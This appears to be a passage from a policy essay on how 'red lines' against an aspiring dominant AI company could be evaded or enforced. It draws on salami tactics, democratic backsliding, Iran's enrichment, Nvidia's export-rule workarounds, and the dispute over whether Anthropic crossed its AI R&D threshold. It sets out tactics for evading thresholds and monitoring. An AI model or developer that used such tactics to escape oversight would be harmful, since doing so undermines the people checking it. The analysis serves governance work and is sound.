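In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrates the tactic with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and is soon almost out of sight. Schelling explains that most commitments go unenforced below some threshold, and nobody knows exactly where it is. For example, no government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered over its border. An opponent can therefore probe, call the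 trespass an accident if anyone objects, and carry on if nobody does. Each unchallenged trespass sets a precedent. An AI company could probe by leaving a small data centre off its declaration and blaming a clerical error if an inspector found it.

Suppose the holders agree to respond to any single deal that adds more than 5 percentage points to the actor's share of the world's chips. The actor could then make ten deals of 4 points each and gain 40 points without a response. If the holders also set a cumulative limit of 10 points, the actor would pass it with the third deal, which would bring its total gain to 12 points.

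A series of small deals can get past the holders even when the rule is well written. Suppose each holder loses 0.1 for every point the actor gains, and 1 by taking part in a joint response. A 4-point deal then harms each holder by only 0.4, so even holders who trust each other completely would let it pass. They would let the next one pass for the same reason, although ten such deals would harm each of them by 4. Responding to the first deal would leave them better off, but they would have reason to do so only if they expected the other nine.

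The American merger presumption has a similar gap if the agencies judge each purchase separately. A company with 25% of a market that buys a rival with 9% adds 450 points to the concentration index, far above the 100 that trigger the presumption. If it reaches the same 34% by buying six rivals with 1.5% each, each purchase adds only between 75 and 97.5 points.

### How elected leaders do it

*Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023) models the same problem in democracies whose leaders gradually escape control. The leader can repeatedly tilt the system in his own favour, and each success raises the chance that he stays in office when voters want him out. If that chance started at zero and each success closed a fifth of the remaining gap to 100%, it would be 20% after one success, 67% after five and 89% after ten.

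In this model, voters sometimes find the leader so much better than the alternatives that they knowingly give up the power to remove him. In other cases they oppose him whoever the challenger is, and he cheats because he can't stay in power otherwise. Both cases have counterparts in AI. Governments that depend on the leading company's models may watch its share rise and keep buying. A company that expects the others to attack it however it behaves has no reason to stop at their line, so they have to leave it alone while it stays below.

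Small steps can even be popular. Grillo and Prato (2019), in *Opportunistic Authoritarians, Reference-Dependent Preferences and Democratic Backsliding*, assume that voters judge an outcome partly by what they had expected. For example, a voter might value an untouched court system at 0.5 and a full assault on it at 0. When the leader threatens the courts, she expects an outcome worth 0.2 on average. He then does only slight damage, an outcome worth 0.4 to her. If her relief at doing better than expected counts as much as the outcome itself, her satisfaction is 0.4 + (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.6, compared with 0.5 if he had never threatened the courts. In their model, voters punish sudden, serious attacks on democratic norms but not necessarily gradual ones. An actor with 30% of the world's chips could exploit this by announcing plans for 45% and settling for 39%.

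*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a model by Chiopris and colleagues in which voters don't know whether their leader wants power for its own sake or only wants to carry out his policies. Voters will tolerate reforms up to a certain size, and in one outcome both kinds of leader propose exactly that size, so the voters learn nothing from his restraint. Similarly, if honest companies and would-be dominators all grow to 39% and stop, the holders can't infer their intentions from their compliance.

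In the other model, by Howell and colleagues, a branch of government that blocks the latest power grab cannot undo the earlier ones, so each success becomes the starting point for the next attempt. Holders who object to the fourth 4-point deal may block it, but the actor keeps the 12 points it already has.

Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2021), in *Democracy by Deterrence*, explain gradual decline differently. Two parties refrain from tilting elections because each could retaliate when it next took office. This threat works only if the law lets both parties go about equally far. If each could legally raise its chance of staying in office from 50% to 70%, and both did so, each would still govern half the time. But if one could reach 90% and the other only 60%, the first would govern 80% of the time and would have little to fear from retaliation.

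Their American example shows how a rule that is neutral on paper can do this. The law forbids statutes that explicitly target voters for their party, but allows redrawing districts in ways that weaken urban voters, most of whom favour one party. Similarly, a limit on AI that exempted data centres abroad would apply to every company but help the one that had most of them. That company could also call everything it did below the limit lawful. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard draws on sixteen real cases and also finds that gradual abuses divide and disorient the opposition.

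### Iran and the 250 kilograms

At the United Nations in September 2012, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a cartoon bomb. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’ for action* quotes him as placing it "before Iran completes the second stage" of enrichment, by which he meant collecting enough uranium of 20% purity to make one bomb after further enrichment. Estimates of that amount ranged from 225 to 250 kg. This was an unusually good tripwire because, as the British Israeli-affairs group BICOM pointed out, anyone could follow Iran's progress in the periodic reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

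Iran went on enriching and stayed below. The inspectors' figures, as Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann, in *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran*, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UN Nuclear Watchdog* (2013) report them, show how:

| Inspectors' report | 20% uranium produced so far | Held as gas, ready for further enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg |
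| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg |
| November 2013 | 410 kg | 196 kg |

Between February and November Iran produced 130 kg, but the stock that counted towards the line grew by only 29 kg. Iran turned much of the rest into uranium oxide, from which it made fuel for a research reactor. In the three months to August the stock grew by 3.8 kg.

*The Thin Red Line* (Makovsky and Tudin, 2013) reports that a senior Israeli official thought Iran had "internalized our red line". Olli Heinonen, a former chief inspector, thought Iran had found a way around it, because it could turn the oxide back into gas within a week, perhaps without anyone noticing. He also estimated that Iran already held as much as 280 kg. That equals everything Iran had produced by February, including the 113 kg set aside for conversion, so he was probably counting material that others left out.

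The oxide's importance depended on how much Iran would lose in converting it back. Davenport and colleagues give expert estimates of losses up to 60%, and expected inspectors to notice the conversion. At a 60% loss, Iran could have recovered 57 kg of its 142 kg of oxide in May, bringing its total to about 239 kg, just under the lowest figure they give for a bomb. The same calculation gives about 282 kg for November. Iran therefore crossed the line between May and November if the recoverable oxide is counted, but stayed well below it if not. In 2013, The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line* reported that Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said Iran had crossed the line and that Netanyahu said it had not.

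The Washington Institute, a think tank, published an argument that Israel had hurt its cause by announcing its red line. President Obama had to reject the Israeli demand in public, which exposed a disagreement between the two allies, and Iran could not comply without looking humiliated. An aspiring dominant actor that wanted to back down would have the same difficulty. If one holder announced a line before the others had agreed to it, that actor would also learn where they disagreed.

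### Chips built to the limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, the rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Verdict reported that an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters the chip "meets the US government's clear test". The Express Tribune found a Chinese server maker offering the A800 in a product whose promotional material had previously featured the A100. Nvidia also modified its faster H100, and Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China* reports that the resulting H800 had about half the H100's transfer rate.

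SemiAnalysis judged that the two chips performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work. Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. The government's restriction applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to reduce only the one that customers would miss least.

In October 2023, officials dropped the transfer rate, which Nvidia had designed around, and added performance density, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Performance density is a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* says the change was partly meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. A data centre chip now needs a full licence if it has a processing performance of at least 4,800,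 or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Some slightly weaker chips need an expedited licence or none, depending on the buyer.

A chip that scores just under 2,400 avoids both bands only if its density is below 3.2, which requires an area of at least 750 square millimetres. Such a chip is half as fast as the old limit allowed and uses a lot of silicon for its speed.

The revised rule was less simple, though. CSET had to go through more than 100 chips to work out which ones it covered. It now included some gaming chips, and officials sorted countries into groups with different requirements. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) described the message to chip designers as "the rules will catch up". The rules took a year to catch up, and the government expected to revise them annually. It could do this alone, but ten holders would have to renegotiate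 each time, and an actor with friends among them could drag out the talks.

### When stopping short is a success

An actor that stays just below the line, at 39% for example, has still stopped. In *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, the political scientist Allison (2013) thought Netanyahu should have welcomed the interim agreement that Iran signed in November 2013, because Iran had to dilute or convert its entire stock of 20% uranium within six months. Netanyahu had based his red line on the size of that stock, so the agreement went further than his line required, but he called it a "historic mistake".

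How much a red line achieved depends on what the actor gave up to stay below it. Iran made a real concession, since turning its uranium oxide back into gas would have taken time and inspectors might have caught it. Nvidia only reduced one chip specification by a third.

Where to set the line also depends on how far the actor could get, starting from just below it, before anyone could stop it. Suppose the danger begins at 50% of the world's chips, the actor can add 2 points a month, and the parties enforcing the line need six months to respond effectively. The line can then be no higher than 38%. If they count the chips only once a quarter, up to three more months may pass before they notice a breach, so the line must drop to 32%. If the actor can add 4 points a month, the line must be at 26% even with continuous counting. This is why a limit works better on chips, which take time to buy and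 install, than on something the actor can release all at once, such as research advances it has saved up while keeping to a limit on finished models.

The restraint on Iran did not last. When Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). Until the bombing, inspectors had access to all the sites that Iran had declared. By November 2026 Iran had still not let them back into any of the bombed ones, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). When an actor approaches a line under inspection, others can at least see how close it is.

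### How measurement error helps the actor

So far we have assumed that the actor's share is known. In practice an inspectorate would publish an estimate, and the actor would know its true share better than the inspectors would.

Suppose the threshold is 30% and the estimate has a standard error of 3 points, so that about two thirds of readings fall within 3 points of the truth. An actor whose true share is 29% will set off the tripwire 37% of the time, and one at 25% will set it off about 5% of the time. These false alarms help the actor when the holders decide how to respond, because any alarm might be false.

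If the inspectors had no idea of the actor's share beforehand, a reading of 31% means there is a 63% chance that the share is above 30%. With the earlier payoffs, a holder needs the chance of a real crossing multiplied by the chance of success to be at least 60% to justify resisting. After a reading of 31%, it must therefore be about 95% sure that the others will join and succeed, so the actor can discourage resistance just by reminding everyone of the margin of error.

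Cautious holders may wait until they are 95% sure that the actor has crossed the 30% line. That requires a reading of about 35%, which in effect raises the line by 5 points. The table compares this with responding at a reading of 30% and at 25%, a threshold the holders might choose to be nearly certain of catching an actor that had really reached 30%.

| Actor's true share | Tripwire at 30% | Tripwire at 35% | Tripwire at 25% |
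|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 25% | 5% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 29% | 37% | 2% | 91% |
| 31% | 63% | 9% | 98% |
| 33% | 84% | 25% | over 99% |
| 35% | 95% | 50% | over 99% |

If the holders insist on proof, the actor also gains by making itself harder to measure. By delaying inspections or hiding its compute, it could double the standard error to 6 points, which would raise the reading the holders need from 35% to 40%. Holders can reverse this incentive by subtracting the margin of error from the line instead of adding it. They would then respond at 25% if the standard error were 3 points and at 20% if it were 6, so an actor that wanted room to grow would have to let inspectors in.

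Averaging four quarterly readings would halve the error if the errors were independent, but it would take a year. It would not correct a mistake that the inspectors repeated every quarter, such as counting a rented data centre for the wrong company. The problem is worse if the actor does the counting, because it can choose the method that keeps it below the line. The EU's gatekeeper presumption requires 45 million European users, so a platform that gets 46 million by one reasonable method and 44 million by another has a reason to use the second.

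### Making the line harder to live under

Every remedy makes the line a little harder for the holders to read as well.

Graduated thresholds replace one line with several. The actor might have to publish its chip purchases at 20%, admit inspectors at 25% and go without new chips at 30%. The first responses are easy for the holders to carry out, so they are easier to believe. Gradual pressure can also favour the holders. When French troops refused to leave the Aosta Valley in Italy in June 1945, Schelling recounts, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until they left, instead of trying to expel them, and it worked. However, the actor can stop below the first threshold with a serious penalty, and the holders have to agree on three lines when agreeing on one was already hard. They could instead tie the response to the size of the excess, for example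 by withholding another 5% of the actor's chip orders for each point above 20%. This would remove the incentive to stop just below a particular level, but it would also leave the holders without a single moment to act, making it hard to coordinate if they can't tell when the others will move.

Cumulative counts deal with salami tactics if the holders agree on where the count starts and whether it ever resets. With a limit of 10 points that never resets, the actor will stop at 9.9, which is far better for the holders than 40. But a company that gained 2 points a year by making better products would reach the limit in five years without doing anything the line was meant to prevent. If the count resets every year, a patient actor can gain 9 points a year and pass 40 in the fifth year. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), an exception in an American rule of January 2025 let sellers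 ship any one recipient up to 26.9 million units of processing performance per calendar year. That equals about 5,600 chips that each score 4,800, and a buyer could take one year's allowance in December and the next in January. The holders could avoid this by counting over any twelve consecutive months.

A safety margin, like the 25% threshold in the table, catches nearly every real crossing. But an actor at 25% would trip the wire half the time despite having done nothing wrong. The margin also gives holders a reason to wait, because everyone knows that the danger starts above 25%. It therefore suits a mild response, such as an inspection, better than a severe one.

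Using several measures works only if crossing the threshold on any one of them is enough to trigger a response. Nvidia got around a rule with two thresholds by dropping below one of them. An actor that has to stay below limits on chips, electricity and new orders all at once has far less room to adjust. But each added measure also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an honest actor has a 5% chance of tripping each of five measures, and the errors are independent, it has a 23% chance of tripping at least one. The holders would also have to watch five numbers and agree on how to count each one.

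A deliberately vague red line would give the actor no exact threshold to stay below. Schelling's example is the Eisenhower administration's announcement in the 1950s that it might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists, depending on whether the attack looked like part of an assault on Taiwan. Schelling also suggests that a country that can't enforce its commitments in every detail may benefit from a reputation for occasionally reacting when it doesn't have to, which works like a randomly placed booby trap.

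An uncertain line can stop an actor earlier than a known one. Suppose an actor would lose everything by tripping the wire. If it knows the line is at 30%, it goes to just under 30%. If it knows only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 35%, it stops at 25%. Going to 26% would bring a 10% risk of losing everything, so the actor would keep 0.9 × 26 = 23.4 points on average, which is less than the 25 it can have for certain.

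The holders would be guessing too. Each might have a different number in mind, and Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments suggest that cooperation collapses when players don't know where the threshold is. To avoid this, the adjudicator could draw a number at random, seal it, and announce only that the actor has crossed it. The holders would all hear this at the same time, without having known the number. They would have to trust the adjudicator not to change the number, or require it to publish an encrypted copy in advance that anyone could check later. They would also have to accept that the alarm might come at 26%, when some of them saw no danger.

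Random timing is a more modest use of the same idea. The line stays at 30%, but the inspectors count the chips on days that nobody can predict, so the actor cannot lend some to a friendly company for the week of the count. The holders lose the fixed date on which they would all notice a missing report, though the adjudicator could still publish its latest findings on a fixed schedule.

A vague line such as "an excessive share of the world's chips" hurts the holders most when one of them would prefer to stay out. If the line is 30% and the measured share is 36%, everyone can see that a holder that does nothing is breaking its promise. Under the vague line, that holder can say it does not consider 36% excessive, and the others cannot show that it is wrong.

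## Redefining the line, or refusing to say it was crossed

Suppose the line is 40% of the world's AI chips and the inspectors count 41%. The holders could still avoid responding. They could raise the threshold to 45%. They could decide that rented chips no longer count, which might put the actor at 36%. Or they could leave the count uncertified, so that the line has not officially been crossed.

The actor gains if holders raise the threshold, reinterpret it, or leave the count uncertified, and so does any holder that fears a fight. Raising the threshold requires a public vote for a weaker rule, and reinterpreting it requires at least an argument. Leaving the count uncertified requires neither, and a holder can do it without breaking its promise, because it only promised to resist a certified crossing.

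Punishing broken promises makes this temptation stronger. In the ten-holder example, joining is worth 5P − 3 on average, where P is the chance of success, and staying out is worth 0. If a holder loses 1 in trust by staying out after a certified crossing, it will join once P reaches 40% instead of 60%. But when P is below 60%, the holder would be better off if nobody certified the crossing, because it could then stay out without losing trust.

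### Presidents who stay

Presidential term limits are among the simplest red lines in politics, and countries write them down years before a president reaches them. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) tracked 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. Roughly two thirds of the attempts succeeded, so about 22% of the presidents who reached the limit stayed past it.

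None of them simply ignored the constitution, although an earlier study had counted nine leaders who did so before 2000. They all found a legal route:

| Method | How often it failed |
|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40% of attempts |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | Never |
| Getting a court to interpret the limit away | Once |
| Installing a successor the president can control, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev | Two thirds of attempts |
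| Postponing the election because of unrest | About a third of attempts |

Amendment was the most common method, used in 66% of attempts. When it failed, it was usually because of widespread popular resistance. In Paraguay and Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the parliament. Versteeg and colleagues note that an amendment is highly visible and gives opponents something to mobilise around.

Colombia's Constitutional Court, which stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term, is the only court that halted a president's attempt to stay past a term limit. Niger's court tried to stop its president but failed. In 30% of the cases where the president stayed, a court had helped the president.

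A leader who controls the judges can choose the court, while one who doesn't may have to risk a public vote, so these failure rates don't prove that a court ruling is safer than an amendment for any given president. Still, the pattern fits the idea that common knowledge helps opponents coordinate. When a president proposes an amendment, every opponent learns at the same moment that the president means to stay, while a ruling on the meaning of a clause is harder to rally against.

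Even plain wording leaves room for interpretation. The American constitution bars anyone from being "elected" president more than twice. The legal scholar Akhil Amar has argued that a president and vice president could therefore swap places and hold power for up to sixteen years. The Bulwark argued that Donald Trump could run for vice president in 2028.

Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that makes them leave office temporarily than a permanent one, because they can hope to return. The break also gives other political forces time to grow stronger. A rule that stopped an aspiring dominant actor from buying chips until its rivals had caught up might likewise meet less evasion than a permanent cap.

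### The coup that Washington did not name

On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army removed the country's elected president, Mohammed Morsi. American law required Washington to stop aid to a country whose army had overthrown its elected leader. Egypt was receiving about $1.55 billion a year in aid, $1.3 billion of it for the military, according to ABC News' *Obama Admin* (2013). The Obama administration saw Egypt as a pillar of regional stability and did not want to end the aid.

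The administration declined to decide whether the law covered the army's action, rather than asking Congress to change the law or arguing that it didn't apply. Reason's *Obama Administration Won't Call Morsi's Removal a 'Coup'* quotes the State Department spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, as saying, "We have determined we are not going to make a determination." She said the law did not require a formal finding and that making one was not in the national interest.

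In a State Department briefing transcript published by Lawfare, a reporter accepted that the law's wording did not oblige the government to decide whether a coup had taken place, but said the law's spirit and past use implied that it should. Newsday reported that the government had made such findings after earlier coups. When the army took over Pakistan in 1999, the United States suspended aid, and in 2001 Congress passed a law restoring it for reasons of national security.

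The Pakistani route was more awkward because aid would have stopped until Congress acted, but it kept the line intact. Everyone knew that Washington had recognised a coup and then chosen to make an exception. After the Egyptian decision, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that "everyone will know that enforcing such laws is a matter of whim".

Avoiding the finding of a coup also made the response unclear. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the White House held up delivery of four F-16 fighter jets without using the word "coup", and that a spokesman for Senator Patrick Leahy said the senator understood that military aid had stopped. If a senator's office could not be sure whether its own government had acted, ten governments trying to act together would have even more trouble telling which of them had.

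The holders could vote separately on a waiver, which would reduce the pressure to deny that the line was crossed. A holder that thought resistance hopeless could then say so openly, and would have less reason to pretend that 41% was 39%. A waiver would still be a failure of resistance, but everyone would know that the actor had crossed the line and who had voted to let it pass.

### When money depends on a word

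Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, was once a threshold in the company's contract with Microsoft. Under the partnership they began in 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny that it had been reached. Press reports in December 2024 said the two companies had privately tied the term to about $100 billion in profits, which accountants could check but which has little to do with intelligence.

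In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

The panel kept OpenAI from judging its own case, but the companies eased the dispute mainly by making less depend on the answer. Holders of AI cannot do the same, since a tripwire that triggers no response would be useless. They should expect both the actor and reluctant holders to fight over any ambiguous wording, and to fight harder when the response is more severe.

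### Companies that revise their own limits

AI companies set their own capability thresholds and can change them. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) notes that Anthropic can also lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them, and says this relaxes commitments without improving protection.

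The companies have a reasonable argument for such clauses. If one of them adopts safeguards and its competitors don't, the public is still exposed to the competitors' models. A similar clause would ruin a resistance pact, though, because a single refusal would release everyone else from their promises. A plan that needs six of ten holders could otherwise survive four refusals, so the pact should release its members only when fewer than six are left.

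Anthropic has revised its policy more substantially. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separated the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. It reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the world might end up less safe. The ten holders would reason in much the same way about resisting alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

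Anthropic also changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025 it compared progress with the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. It now compares progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. If that fastest pace were 1.3 times the 2018 to 2024 average, a doubling would now mean 2.6 times that average instead of 2. The new baseline may well be better, because it is meant to isolate AI's contribution, but it moves the threshold even though the policy still describes it as a doubling.

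Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that if a leading company's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't. He would still like them to honour thresholds that they think shouldn't count. His argument about safety commitments applies more strongly to the holders, because they have to predict one another's decisions as well as make good ones.

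### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

The best-documented dispute over whether an AI company has crossed its own line concerns this threshold. It is a safety threshold, but a company whose AI is speeding up its own research may also be building a lead that nobody else can close.

According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, and automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the speed-up. Anthropic also meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

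Anthropic itself judges whether its models have crossed the line. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the models had become too capable for Anthropic's tests by the time of its February 2026 risk report, and the report's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. It objected to the small sample and the survey's wording, among other things, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

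Later statements moved gradually towards a crossing. The quotations in this table come from Zinner and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI makes research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version, which METR read | Central estimate just below 2, but "it seems plausible we do exceed" it |
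| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's two reports | Plausibly crossed by 15 July, and progress in October about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Met, on the basis of expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

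METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private report's figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but it did not show how close the call was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

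Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for their second report and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a broad index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

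The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below 2, so the finding depends partly on how one reads the rule. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Someone who wanted to avoid the finding could insist that AI must double progress by itself, although the policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the policy alongside METR's report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the line. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

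Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

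An aspiring dominant actor could give the same reason for secrecy, often truthfully, because evidence that proves a lead may also help rivals close it. The holders would then have to trust the evaluator's verdict. METR controlled its own conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a review of another part of the August report, although it made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

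There is a good argument for Anthropic's decision to act on expected progress. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that produced it, and Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had once recognised an acceleration only afterwards. A tripwire based on forecasts would be valuable to the ten holders, who need time to respond. But METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted material, and Anthropic didn't identify in its filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A company that forecasts progress in private could as easily predict a slowdown when a crossing would be inconvenient.

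Admitting that a line was crossed is also easier when the consequences are small. Anthropic plans to record its critical development work, strengthen its security and publish further reports, and it is still "evaluating the implications" of the finding. A prospectus is also an odd place to raise an alarm. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about risks there, but investors may also like to hear that research is speeding up. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A holder that read the filing could not assume that the other nine had read it.

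### Choosing the adjudicator

The holders have several candidates for the job of deciding whether the actor has crossed:

| Adjudicator | What it can see | Main way a crossing goes undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| The actor itself | Everything | It reads a close result in its own favour |
| Embedded evaluators | What the actor shows them | The actor withholds evidence or ends their access |
| Expert panel | What the parties submit | The parties fight over who sits on it |
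| Court | What lawyers can obtain and prove | The government controls the judges, or the case takes years |
| Open data feed | What anyone can measure | The actor games the measurement |

In a contest over domination, the aspiring dominant actor is the worst choice to judge whether a line was crossed, however well it knows the facts. Courts are better suited to disputes about past conduct than to a race, as the five-year case against Meta showed, and a domestic court may be the actor's own. With an open data feed, anyone can compare the published number with the threshold. Nobody has to make a finding, so a reluctant holder has nothing to postpone. But a feed works only for quantities such as chip counts, and someone still has to handle honest mistakes in it.

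A panel could do that without being able to block the response by failing to act, if the published reading stood until the panel overturned it. Suppose each of five panellists independently has a 20% chance of siding with the actor whatever the evidence. If three must vote to confirm a crossing, the actor's supporters will block a real crossing 5.8% of the time. If the reading stands unless four vote to overturn it within two weeks, that falls to 0.7%.

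The same rule makes false alarms harder to correct. If each of the five panellists is instead 20% likely to side with the actor's rivals, a false alarm will survive 26% of the time, compared with 5.8% under the majority rule. The holders might accept that risk when the response is an inspection, but insist on a majority before cutting off the actor's chips.

The World Trade Organization has a rule of this kind, under which a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. The United States got around it by refusing to approve new appeal judges. Since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, so a losing country can stall a ruling by appealing. The holders should therefore also decide who takes a panellist's seat if they cannot agree on a replacement. Mengesha suggests an independent technical panel with rotating membership for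 a public registry, where companies and governments would file in advance how they would respond to specified events. The registry would time-stamp each filing, so anyone who later reworded a plan would leave a record.

### Slowing down changes to the line

A notice period removes much of the reason to change a threshold in a hurry. Suppose the line is at 40%, changes take effect after twelve months, and the actor is gaining 2 points a month. To raise the line before reaching it, the actor must win the vote by the time its share is 16%. Few holders would feel pressure to agree at that point, and the proposal would be an early warning.

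South Korea's constitution has a stricter version. An amendment that extends the president's term or permits re-election does not apply to the president in office when it was proposed. Likewise, the holders could decide that a higher threshold does not apply to any actor above, say, half the old one.

Requiring a supermajority for any change helps less than it seems to, because it makes a line harder to tighten as well as to weaken. If eight of ten holders must agree, three friends of the actor can block a tighter limit. That matters for measurements that become outdated, such as limits on training operations, which permit more capable models each year. The holders could require eight votes to loosen a limit but only six to tighten it. They would then have to avoid using the easier vote against an ordinary competitor, so a tighter limit should also come with some notice.

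Holders have good reasons to allow revision. They will draw the line before they understand exactly what they fear, and Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a tripwire's credibility and create pressure to relax it. If they cannot correct a threshold openly, they will probably learn to ignore it, as Washington ignored its coup law. They may also refuse to sign. Companies already resist fixed triggers, Mengesha argues, because ambiguity gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and a permanent number would strengthen that resistance.

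Reviews could happen on fixed dates, perhaps every two years, whether or not any actor was near the line. Holders would have to propose any change, give reasons for it, and apply the old threshold until the new one took effect. An unscheduled review should need the same eight votes as loosening a limit, since the actor's friends would be the most likely to ask for one.

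## The response that crossing sets off

Suppose the inspectors have counted 41%, nobody has moved the line, and the adjudicator has confirmed the crossing. Every holder knows this and knows that the others know it. But if each expects the rest to issue a statement and go on selling chips, the tripwire will only have coordinated their inaction.

An unanswered crossing also makes the next attempt at coordination less likely to succeed. In the ten-holder example, joining is worthwhile once a holder puts the others' chance of joining at about 54%. A holder that had guessed 60% before the crossing might guess 40% after seeing everyone stay out, and the others might lower their guesses for the same reason.

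### Acting on an uncertain alarm

The holders will rarely be certain that an alarm is real. Let p be the chance that it is, C the cost of responding to a false alarm, and H the harm of ignoring a real one. Responding costs (1 − p)C on average, and ignoring the alarm costs pH, so the holders should respond if

p ≥ C/(C + H).

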